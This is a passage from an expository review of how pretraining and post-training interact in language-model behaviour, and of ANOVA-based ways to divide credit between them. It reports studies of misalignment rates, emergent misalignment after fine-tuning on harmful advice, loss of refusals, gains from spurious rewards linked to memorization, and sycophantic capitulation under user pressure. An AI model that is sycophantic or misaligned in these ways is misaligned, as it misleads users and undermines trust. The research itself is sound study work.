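The base models' prompts began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, but the post-trained models' prompts in the table did not. The closest match among the alternatives that Tice and colleagues tried is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." With it, the post-trained unfiltered model scored 41.0%, only 3.7 points below its base rate, and the post-trained model with aligned documents scored 12.4%, 3.2 points above its base rate. These changes are modest given standard errors of 1 to 2 points on each rate. With a system prompt that called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents scored 9.3%, almost exactly its base rate.

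However, the researchers also trained five other models on aligned documents, either adding the documents only late in training or combining them with filtered text. Post-training raised the misalignment rate of all five under every system prompt. With no system prompt, one model's rate rose from 0.9% to 15.2%. The rates before post-training were so low that they had little room to fall, but that doesn't explain why they rose.

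The difference in prompts is less of a problem for the misaligned documents, because that reversal comes from comparing the two base models with each other and the two post-trained models with each other. After post-training, the model with misaligned documents was below the unfiltered one under all four system prompts, by 8.0 to 15.7 points. The increase in the base model is less certain, because it was 6.1 points on the article questions but only 0.5 on the textbook questions. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model went from 39.6% before post-training to 29.2% after it, while the model with misaligned documents went from 40.1% to 19.0%. Even if the two base models were equal on those questions, the effects of the stages would not be additive on any scale, because an additive post-training effect would take equal starting rates to equal final rates.

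A more serious limitation is that Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at about $35,000 per run, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs. The unfiltered model came from an earlier project and had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. A model that always chose the first answer would score 50% on this test, so this tendency may have affected the baseline rate for all the comparisons. The models were also small, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The test only recorded which of two answers a model picked, which is much easier to measure than what it would do as an agent.

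### The same kind of document, early or late

The effect of the misaligned documents also depended on when they appeared. Some models were trained on them only in midtraining, and others only in a final step of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from them. Both schedules used about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model trained on them throughout.

| When the model saw misaligned documents | Base model | After post-training | Change in log-odds |
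|---|---|---|---|
| Never, apart from those in the web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | −0.41 |
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | −1.03 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | −0.93 |
| Final step only | 73.5% | 45.7% | −1.19 |

The late documents raised the final rate by about 10 points, while documents throughout training lowered it by 8. Yet post-training lowered the log-odds by similar amounts in all three models with misaligned documents, and by more than twice as much as in the unfiltered model. The final rates differed mainly because the late documents had made the base models much more misaligned. The schedules differ in both timing and quantity, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

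The model that saw misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, although the proportion of such documents stayed the same. This drop remains puzzling, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup that would explain it. If a second run didn't show the same drop, the base rate would be higher, and the final rate might no longer be below that of the unfiltered model.

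### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had already found a similar reversal with toxic language. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the posts from 0% to 25% of the corpus, training two models for each mixture. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, from 0 to 100.

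| | Clean corpus | 10% toxic corpus | Effect of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

With DPO, the interaction is −11.4 − 8.1 = −19.5 points. The pattern was stronger on a second set of prompts, where toxic text added 14.9 points before DPO and removed 16.7 after it. The reversal after supervised fine-tuning is small, but fine-tuning still eliminated an 8-point disadvantage. Adding more toxic text did not always help, since the ToxiGen score after DPO was lowest, at 26.9, with 15% toxic text and rose to 29.3 with 20%.

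Li and colleagues propose that a model must represent toxicity clearly before later training can push the model away from it. Researchers often treat a concept in a network as a direction in the space of its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as

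$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

The overlap is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.1, the same change would move them only 1 unit away from medical vocabulary.

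In a miniature network that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell sharply as the researchers added more data containing it. They couldn't measure entanglement as directly in the Olmo models, so they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize toxic text from the activations of different parts of each network. The probes were more accurate for the model trained with 25% toxic text than for the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The improvement was more noticeable among the most accurate probes.

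The researchers then used these probes to steer the models, shifting their activations away from toxicity as they generated text. Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean model and from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model with 10% toxic text, with very little loss in either model's ability to predict ordinary text. This is good evidence that the proposed mechanism operates in steering, which acts directly on the toxicity direction. It is weaker evidence about DPO, which could reduce toxicity without using that direction.

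*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had reported a related trade-off. Removing toxic text from the corpus made a model less likely to produce toxic language but worse at recognizing it. Tice and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Post-training lowered the misalignment rate by 23.9 points in the model with added misaligned documents, by 9.8 points in the unfiltered model, and by almost nothing in the filtered model, whose pretraining data contained very little about AI.

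Later training can draw on what a model already represents, but it can also supply what the model lacks. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, analyzed a simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems. In their model, balanced pretraining data can create abilities that only later training brings out. But the most useful examples for supervised fine-tuning are those that are hard for the pretrained model, because they fill gaps that pretraining left.

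### Models that test the same and train differently

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for models that score the same before a stage of training but differently after it. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: two types of web page, mathematics, synthetic educational material, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those responses.

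All six copies received identical supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, the copy with safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the main web copy refused 89.5%. Each fine-tuned model then went through two separate forms of further training, neither aimed at refusals. DPO on general preference data lowered the refusal rates by 24.0 and 32.2 percentage points, respectively. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task lowered them by 6.1 and 16.9 points, even though both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

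Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training three times, but not the pretraining. The difference after DPO was 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one post-training run. In a smaller experiment with another model, Pythia, the loss was 10.5 points with safety text and 25.3 with web text. However, the safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, so the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than good judgment about when to refuse. A classifier also found little difference in how harmful the two OLMo copies' responses were.

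The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, DPO lowered the refusal rate by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by about 36 when it came first. This difference is hard to explain if the model only needs to represent harmful behavior, unless it largely lost that representation during the 500 million tokens after the safety text. They looked for a mechanism and didn't find one. DPO changed the parameters of both main copies by about the same amount, and a probe for refusal didn't clearly separate them. The text discussing AI conduct contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but the copy trained on it gained no consistent protection, so the safety copy had probably not just memorized how refusals are worded.

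*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference, this time in mathematical ability. Two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Rescaling the scores can't make these gains equal, because both start from the same score. Comparing only the best runs may exaggerate the typical difference, though.

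### Random rewards

The most surprising interactions come from reinforcement learning with rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several families of models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. In some runs, they gave each answer a reward with 50% probability, whether or not it was correct.

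Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Rewarding only selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. Whether this reinforcement learning appears to work well without a meaningful reward therefore depends on which model is tested.

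Shao and colleagues suspected that the training was amplifying something Qwen had learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen's answers reasoned in Python code, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for its other answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of code-style answers above 90%. A revised version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how this could happen. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of each token, and this limit, known as clipping, favors behavior that is already common as a side effect.

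The shift toward code can't account for the entire gain. At the original accuracies, raising the share of code-style answers from 65% to 90% would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer used code, the gain would be only 11.5 points. The rest must come from higher accuracy within one or both kinds of answer.

Some of Qwen's improvement from spurious rewards may come from memorized problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results give this some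 support. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data had been collected, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that memorization is not the whole explanation and reports gains in uncontaminated settings.

The gains also depend on how accurate the model was before reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the accuracy a model can reach without further training when its prompt includes a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen's initial accuracy was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise it substantially. As with the coding agents, the gain credited to training therefore depends partly on how researchers prompt the model when they measure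 its initial accuracy.

Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the data. Mao and colleagues come closer by comparing checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. Near the start of pretraining, correct and random rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points, but the runs were split, with four of the eight reaching between 59% and 77.5% accuracy. The effect of random rewards also varied across the twelve midtraining checkpoints, where the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

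The first midtraining checkpoint gained more than the last pretraining checkpoint even when both learned from the same answers. The researchers tested this because models produce different answers, and the later checkpoint might have had better ones to learn from. They saved a set of answers, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on the same data. With answers from the midtraining checkpoint, the pretraining checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points and the midtraining checkpoint gained 13.7. With answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5.

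The two checkpoints started at 2.5% and 13.5%, so their average gains of 2.9 and 13.7 points raised the log-odds of the average accuracy by 0.80 and 0.87. Most of this interaction would therefore disappear if we measured the gains in log-odds. The best runs differ much more, at 14% for the earlier checkpoint and 57% for the later one, which suggests that midtraining made large improvements possible but not reliable.

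Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy on math problems even when the training data contains none. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and again used random rewards. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, the best run raised a midtraining checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt consisted only of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Neither the rewards nor the random tokens indicated how to solve the problems, so the ability must have come from earlier training, but reinforcement learning made the model use it.

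### When the interaction is small

If the effects of two stages are nearly additive, dividing credit between them leaves little to dispute. Such cases are probably more common than published experiments suggest, because researchers tend to look for interactions where they expect to find them.

In Lu and colleagues' study, most changes to the final 500 million tokens made little difference to later training. Mathematical text and the second type of web page gave no protection against the loss of refusals, and the discussions of AI conduct had almost no overall effect. The advantage of safety text also shrank as that text became a smaller part of the model's training, from 9.1 points when the model had already seen 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The last figure is small partly because both models still refused more than 99% of requests on one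 of the three tests after DPO, which left little room for a difference.

The decline suggests that 500 million tokens of safety text would have little effect at the end of a modern pretraining run, but a company could use more. Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining equal about 1.7% of its pretraining, a larger proportion than the 1% that produced a clear effect here. Developers could therefore use that proportion of safety text, although only a small part of Olmo 3's midtraining data concerned safety.

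Tice and colleagues found little interaction when they continued training their finished assistants on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Models from every corpus roughly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, although the researchers had expected that the models might drift back toward their base rates.

They also fine-tuned the four main assistants on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, to see whether aligned documents in pretraining would prevent this narrow training from having broad effects. The documents did not prevent this, and all four models began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The rates varied by model, but no corpus gave consistently better results.

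## Shares of the differences among many models

When researchers apply each of several post-training recipes to each of several base models, they get a table of behavior rates. Analysis of variance is the standard way to summarize such a table. It divides the differences among the results into a part for the base model, a part for the recipe, a part for their interaction and a part for chance. These parts always add up to 100%, so they look like the percentage split that removal effects could not provide. Biologists have long used the same method to compare heredity with environment, and their dispute over what the percentages mean applies almost directly to training stages.

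### Dividing the spread

Let $Y_{ijk}$ be the behavior rate when base model $i$ goes through recipe $j$ in training run $k$. Runs of the same combination differ only in their random seed, a number that settles chance details such as the order of the training examples. Write each result as

$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the results, $\alpha_i$ is how far the average for base model $i$ lies above or below it, and $\beta_j$ is the same for recipe $j$. Adding these three terms may not give the actual average for the combination. The interaction term $\gamma_{ij}$ makes up the difference, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the departure of a single run from the combination's average. If every combination has the same number of runs, then

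$$\sum(Y_{ijk}-\mu)^2=\sum\alpha_i^2+\sum\beta_j^2+\sum\gamma_{ij}^2+\sum\varepsilon_{ijk}^2,$$

where each sum is over all runs. Dividing each sum on the right by the total on the left gives the variance shares. With only one run per combination, nobody can separate the interaction from chance.

This calculation treats the rates in the four-model example as exact, ignoring chance variation. The average rate is 24.25%. Models with the ordinary corpus average 8.95% and models with the altered corpus average 39.55%, each 15.3 points from the overall average. For post-training, the averages are 5.5% and 43%, each 18.75 points from the overall average. The interaction term is 10.8 points in each cell, a quarter of the 43.2-point interaction. The sums of squares are $4\times15.3^2=936$ for the corpus, $4\times18.75^2=1{,}406$ for post-training and $4\times10.8^2=467$ for the interaction, out of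 a total of 2,809.

Now replace the ordinary corpus with one that gives a base rate of 8% instead of 1%. If the altered post-training still adds 3 to the log-odds, it raises that rate to 63.6%. The shares change completely:

| | Corpora with base rates of 1% and 10% | Corpora with base rates of 8% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 33% | 0.4% |
| Post-training | 50% | 99.5% |
| Interaction | 17% | 0.1% |

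The fourth model has the same corpus and post-training in both columns, and it gives in 69.1% of the time in both. Only the other models differ.

The shares also depend on how many models of each kind the collection contains. Suppose the four rates keep their original values, but eighteen of twenty models have the altered post-training and two have the ordinary post-training, with each group split evenly between the two corpora. The corpus share then rises from 33% to 77%, and the post-training share falls from 50% to 17%.

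### Swapping instruction data between base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a crossed design to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists study in people. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. OLMo's is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

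They measured 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks the model what percentage of something to allocate to a purpose, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and is positive if the answers shift in the direction of the expected bias.

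OLMo and T5 suited the experiment because some of their biases had moved in opposite directions during their usual fine-tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score had risen from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32. Since both models started close to zero, a before-and-after comparison would attribute nearly all of both final scores to fine-tuning. But when the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the models based on OLMo still had negative scores and most of those based on T5 still had positive ones. The same was true of the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes. The direction of these biases evidently depended on something in the base models that didn't show up in their own scores.

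To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They grouped the models by base model, then by instruction data, and calculated how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from those in the other group, its silhouette is

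$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the grouping makes no difference.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

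Models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer together than models with different instruction data, and the silhouette score for this grouping was not significantly better than chance. When the researchers used a separate score for each of 6,000 scenarios, the silhouette scores for both groupings were better than chance, at 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data.

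These results support the ranking, but not the statement that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases" if it refers to the whole pattern. Itzhak and colleagues also report an index that compares the variance between groups with the variance within them. Its values imply that the base model accounts for roughly 20% of the spread among the 32-score patterns and the instruction data for roughly 13%, while random labels would account for about 9%. Interaction and chance account for the remaining two-thirds or so.

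Chance probably accounts for much of that remainder. For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another a much higher one. Even after averaging over three seeds, the scores correlated only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original models fine-tuned on the same datasets. Part of this mismatch may instead arise because the researchers, to save money, trained a small set of added parameters and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

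This experiment used only two base models and two instruction datasets, so "pretraining" here means the difference between OLMo and T5, which also differ in size and architecture. "Instruction data" means the difference between Tulu-2 and Flan, both general-purpose collections. Adding a third dataset, written to correct these biases, might have raised the share for instruction data without changing any of the models already in the table. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ranking among versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on another set of conversations. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to OLMo and T5 or to the less compute-intensive fine-tuning, but this second test also used only two base models and two general-purpose datasets.

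### Which questions make a model give in

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger study, attributes more to post-training. It followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints to study sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. In one of its 240 moral questions, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same verdicts. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and asked for the verdict again. The effect of pressure is how much more likely the model is to switch its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

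Averaged over all the questions, this effect was usually present before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of switching by 54 percentage points. Across 29 models, the effect rose or fell by a median of only 11 points between the base model and the released one.

The particular questions on which a model gave in were a different matter. Huang and Cai call the list of pressure effects, one for each question, an item map. They tested how well the map at an earlier checkpoint predicted the map of the released model. Because some answers change easily even without pressure, they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers after neutral remarks or none. Then they added the checkpoint's map and calculated how much the error fell on questions they had not used to fit the prediction:

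$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error using the unpressured answers and the map}}{\text{squared error using the unpressured answers alone}}.$$

The result is 0 if the map adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining error. This too is a share of variance, but the variance is among questions put to one model instead of among models. The researchers applied it to six released models that each had a sibling, meaning another model post-trained from the same base. For opposing opinions on the moral questions, they found:

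| Source of the map | Value of $I$ |
|---|---|
| Base model | At most 0.15 |
| Best sibling | At most 0.44 |
| The model's own checkpoint after DPO | 0.85 to 0.98 |

Models built on the same Llama 3.1 base could differ sharply on a single question. On the peanut question, disagreement raised the probability of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model.

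These values are good evidence about when a pattern appeared, but they are not shares of credit. The checkpoint after DPO includes whatever the model kept from pretraining, and subtracting one value from another would repeat the problems of before-and-after measurement. The checkpoint also predicts the released model well partly because, in most of these models, little changed after DPO. Huang and Cai did not try the same recipe on different bases, so the pattern might depend on the combination of base and recipe.

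What a model keeps from its base model depends on how it is trained after pretraining. Five versions of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning. For these versions, the base model's map had values of $I$ between 0.33 and 0.94 when results for all kinds of pressure were pooled.

Huang and Cai's findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. The cross-tuning experiment included different base models, which could account for some of the differences. Sibling models have the same base model, so pretraining's share of the differences between them must be zero, however much it influenced them all.

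### The argument from heredity

Geneticists use the analysis of variance to calculate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Around 1970, some writers argued that IQ scores were highly heritable and that spending on education would therefore do little to raise them. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that heritability could not support this conclusion.

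Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. For the same reason, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Researchers who want a percentage therefore ask how much of the variation in height goes with genetic variation. Lewontin objects that they then treat the answer as if it were about the causes of height itself.

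Lewontin calls the answer local because it depends on which genes and environments are present in the population and how common they are. The 8% corpus illustrates this. For the same reason, a high heritability doesn't make a trait hard to change. Lewontin's example is inherited disorders of metabolism, some of which doctors can treat by changing the patient's diet.

Variance shares don't even predict how much variation would remain if one factor stopped varying. In the four-model example, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 702. It would fall to 681 if every model had the altered post-training and to 20 if every model had the ordinary one, whereas the corpus's 33% share would suggest about 234 in either case. Giving every model the altered corpus would increase the variance to 873, because that corpus makes models more sensitive to differences in post-training. Lewontin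 describes the same paradox for genes and environments.

Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four behavior rates is a small norm of reaction for training stages. In an experiment he cites, fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at different rates at three temperatures, and the curves often crossed, so the better chromosome at one temperature was worse at another. Tice and colleagues found a similar crossing, in which documents about misbehaving AI raised the misalignment rate of base models but lowered that of post-trained ones.

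The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), distinguishes how much a factor contributes to one outcome from how much difference it makes within a population. Physicists can say whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration because they can calculate each force from the properties of the particle and its surroundings. Suppose gravity contributes 9 units of a particle's acceleration and electricity contributes 1. If every other particle in the population is subject to the same gravity but a different electrical force, electricity accounts for all of the variance in acceleration. If the electrical force is the same for every particle and gravity differs, gravity accounts for all of it. Which force explains the variance therefore depends on the rest of the population, even though the forces on the first particle are the same in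 both cases.

Lewontin makes an exception for traits in which genes and environment are additive, since the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment. But the percentages can still change. In the four-model example, the stages are exactly additive in log-odds, yet the corpus share is 39% when the other corpus has a base rate of 1% and 0.7% when it has a base rate of 8%. The 39% is also lower than the corpus's part of the total change in log-odds, which is 2.4 out of 5.4, or 44%, because squaring the effects gives the larger one a disproportionate share.

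### The case for variance shares

The philosopher Neven Sesardic defends heritability in *Heritability and Causality* (1993). Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, identifies four claims in his defense: a local cause is still a cause, results can carry over to similar populations, additivity is not especially rare, and heritability is useful in research. For example, heritability can help cancer researchers decide which factors to study further.

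Oftedal accepts the claim about local causes, that a difference in one factor can produce a difference in a trait under present conditions even if it would not under others. Oftedal is more skeptical about similar populations, because it is hard to know whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter. The same difficulty arises for language models, although their training is often much better recorded than anyone's childhood. Lu and colleagues found that the order of the last 500 million tokens could affect how well a model kept its refusals, which few people would have guessed from a description of the two corpora.

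Egeland (2023) argues more cautiously in *Heritability and Etiology* that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait, provided that genes and environments don't vary together too closely. A thought experiment from 1972 shows why this condition matters. In a society that denied schooling to red-haired children, genes for red hair would predict low test scores, but discrimination would be the cause.

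Crossed experiments such as cross-tuning meet this condition because the researchers give every base model the same set of recipes. If the base model's share is clearly larger than chance would produce, switching the base model changes the behavior under at least one of those recipes. Public models don't meet the condition because companies usually apply their own post-training to their own base models. If a regression on public models shows an effect of model family, the cause could be the base model, the company's recipe or both.

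Genetics provides considerable evidence that the effects of genes add together, though this evidence doesn't cover how genes combine with the environment. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. Some of their evidence came from 86 traits in Australian twins, for which the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Additive effects would produce this two-to-one ratio, because fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation that identical twins share.

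Hill and colleagues also explain how genes that interact strongly can produce mostly additive variance. In one of their models, two genes affect a trait only through their interaction. The additive share of the variance is zero if both variants of each gene are equally common, but 88% if one variant of each has a frequency of 10%. When a variant is rare, nearly everyone who has it also has the common variant of the other gene, so its average effect predicts the trait well.

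The same thing can happen with training stages. Suppose that altering either stage alone raises a behavior rate from 10% to 50%, but altering both leaves it at 10%. In a collection with equal numbers of the four possible models, the interaction accounts for all of the variance. If each alteration instead appears in one model in ten, independently of the other, the interaction's share falls to 22%. A small interaction share could therefore reflect how few models in the collection have both alterations, in which case it would be a poor guide to the effect of combining them.

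Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, showed that the large additive share partly results from the order of calculation. The usual method first fits the best additive model and assigns only what is left to other kinds of gene action. Huang and Mackay gave priority to other kinds instead. One model assumed that the rarer variant of each gene affected height only in people with two copies, and another assumed interactions between randomly chosen pairs of genetic markers. In data on human height, each model accounted for a larger estimated share of the variance than the additive one. By the usual reasoning, additive effects would then be unimportant, a conclusion Huang and Mackay regard as equally mistaken.

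The additive share can also differ widely between environments. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports on yeast grown under ten conditions. After 72 hours, genetic differences accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in growth under every condition, but the additive share ranged from 38% in a rich medium to 76% with cadmium chloride.

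Testing whether training stages are additive therefore requires changing both stages and measuring the results. A tiny interaction share is weak evidence of additivity if the models are alike. The interaction accounts for 17% of the variance in behavior rates with the 1% corpus but only 0.1% with the 8% corpus, although the stages follow the same rule in both cases.

### Effects against a named contrast

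The philosopher Robert Northcott, in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), proposes replacing variance shares with a simple difference. The strength of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ is

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W)-E(C_0\ \&\ W),$$

where $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is a specified alternative and $W$ stands for the background conditions, which stay the same. This is the counterfactual effect of a stage with its comparison condition written into the formula.

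Northcott illustrates the advantage with invented data on plant height, in which a farmer uses equal amounts of three fertilizers on equal numbers of three breeds. Fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance and breed for 3%. But the farmer's budget may allow only a small change in the fertilizer mix, which would raise the average height by 3 units, or a complete switch to the best breed, which would raise it by 5. The switch is the better investment despite breed's small share of the variance. If the choice were between a larger change in fertilizer, adding 7.5 units, and a partial change of breed, adding 2.5, the fertilizer change would be better.

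Northcott also disputes the common view that credit can't be divided for an individual. In one example, a plant of the best breed with the best fertilizer is 85 units tall. The breed is responsible for 5 of those units compared with the next-best breed, and the fertilizer for 30 compared with the average one. If the comparison is with no genes or no environment at all, each is responsible for all 85 units, because the plant wouldn't exist without either one. Northcott thinks people who say credit can't be divided are implicitly making this last comparison.

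In the four-model example, the altered corpus adds 52.2 points to the fourth model's rate compared with the 1% corpus and 5.5 points compared with the 8% corpus. Training more models doesn't change either figure, and a developer considering either replacement can use them. But when stages interact, removal effects don't add up even if the comparison is specified. Northcott's example of invented plants doesn't have this problem.

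A variance share also involves an unstated contrast. The variance due to the corpus equals half the average squared difference between the average rates of two corpora drawn at random from the collection. In the original example, two random draws give different corpora half the time, and their averages differ by 30.6 points, so the variance is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times30.6^2=234$, which is 33% of 702. In effect, the analysis of variance compares each corpus with a typical member of the collection. This comparison is sensible when someone wants to know about the collection itself.

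For example, a buyer may want to predict how a model will behave without testing it. If the model is equally likely to be any of the four in the example, the best guess is 24.25%, with an average squared error of 702. Knowing the model's corpus reduces the error by 33%, to 468, and knowing its post-training reduces it by 50%, to 351. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why the collection contains the models it does, as long as the buyer's model is one of them.

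Variance shares can also help developers choose base models. Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance can predict how a population will respond to selection, and breeders use it for this. Suppose a developer tests many combinations of base model and recipe and picks those that score 10 points above average. If base models account for 40% of the variance, the selected base models should still average about 4 points above the mean when paired with recipes drawn at random from the same set. The rest of the advantage came from the recipes, their interaction with the base models, or luck.

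The share due to chance shows whether one training run per recipe is enough to compare recipes. If different seeds produce as much variation as different recipes, a developer who trains only one model with each recipe may choose the worse recipe by chance.

Predictive measures like Huang and Cai's can also help an auditor decide which models to test. Huang and Cai looked for the 20% of questions on which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 changed its answers most under pressure. Of the questions they selected by testing the model's own DPO checkpoint, 90% were in this group, compared with 50% of those they selected by testing a sibling. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the model's own earlier checkpoint, though the comparison doesn't show how much either training stage contributed to the sycophancy.

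## Rules for dividing a joint effect

In the four-model example, only the 43.2-point interaction prevents us from splitting the 68.1-point rise between the two stages. The four rates don't show which stage the interaction's points belong to, but people can still agree on a rule for dividing them. Business partners do this when they share a profit that neither could have made alone, and courts do it when several people cause one injury. Once there is a rule, every stage gets a percentage and the percentages add up to 100. This is the best argument for saying that a behavior comes, say, 45% from pretraining. But several reasonable rules give very different percentages.

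### The Shapley value

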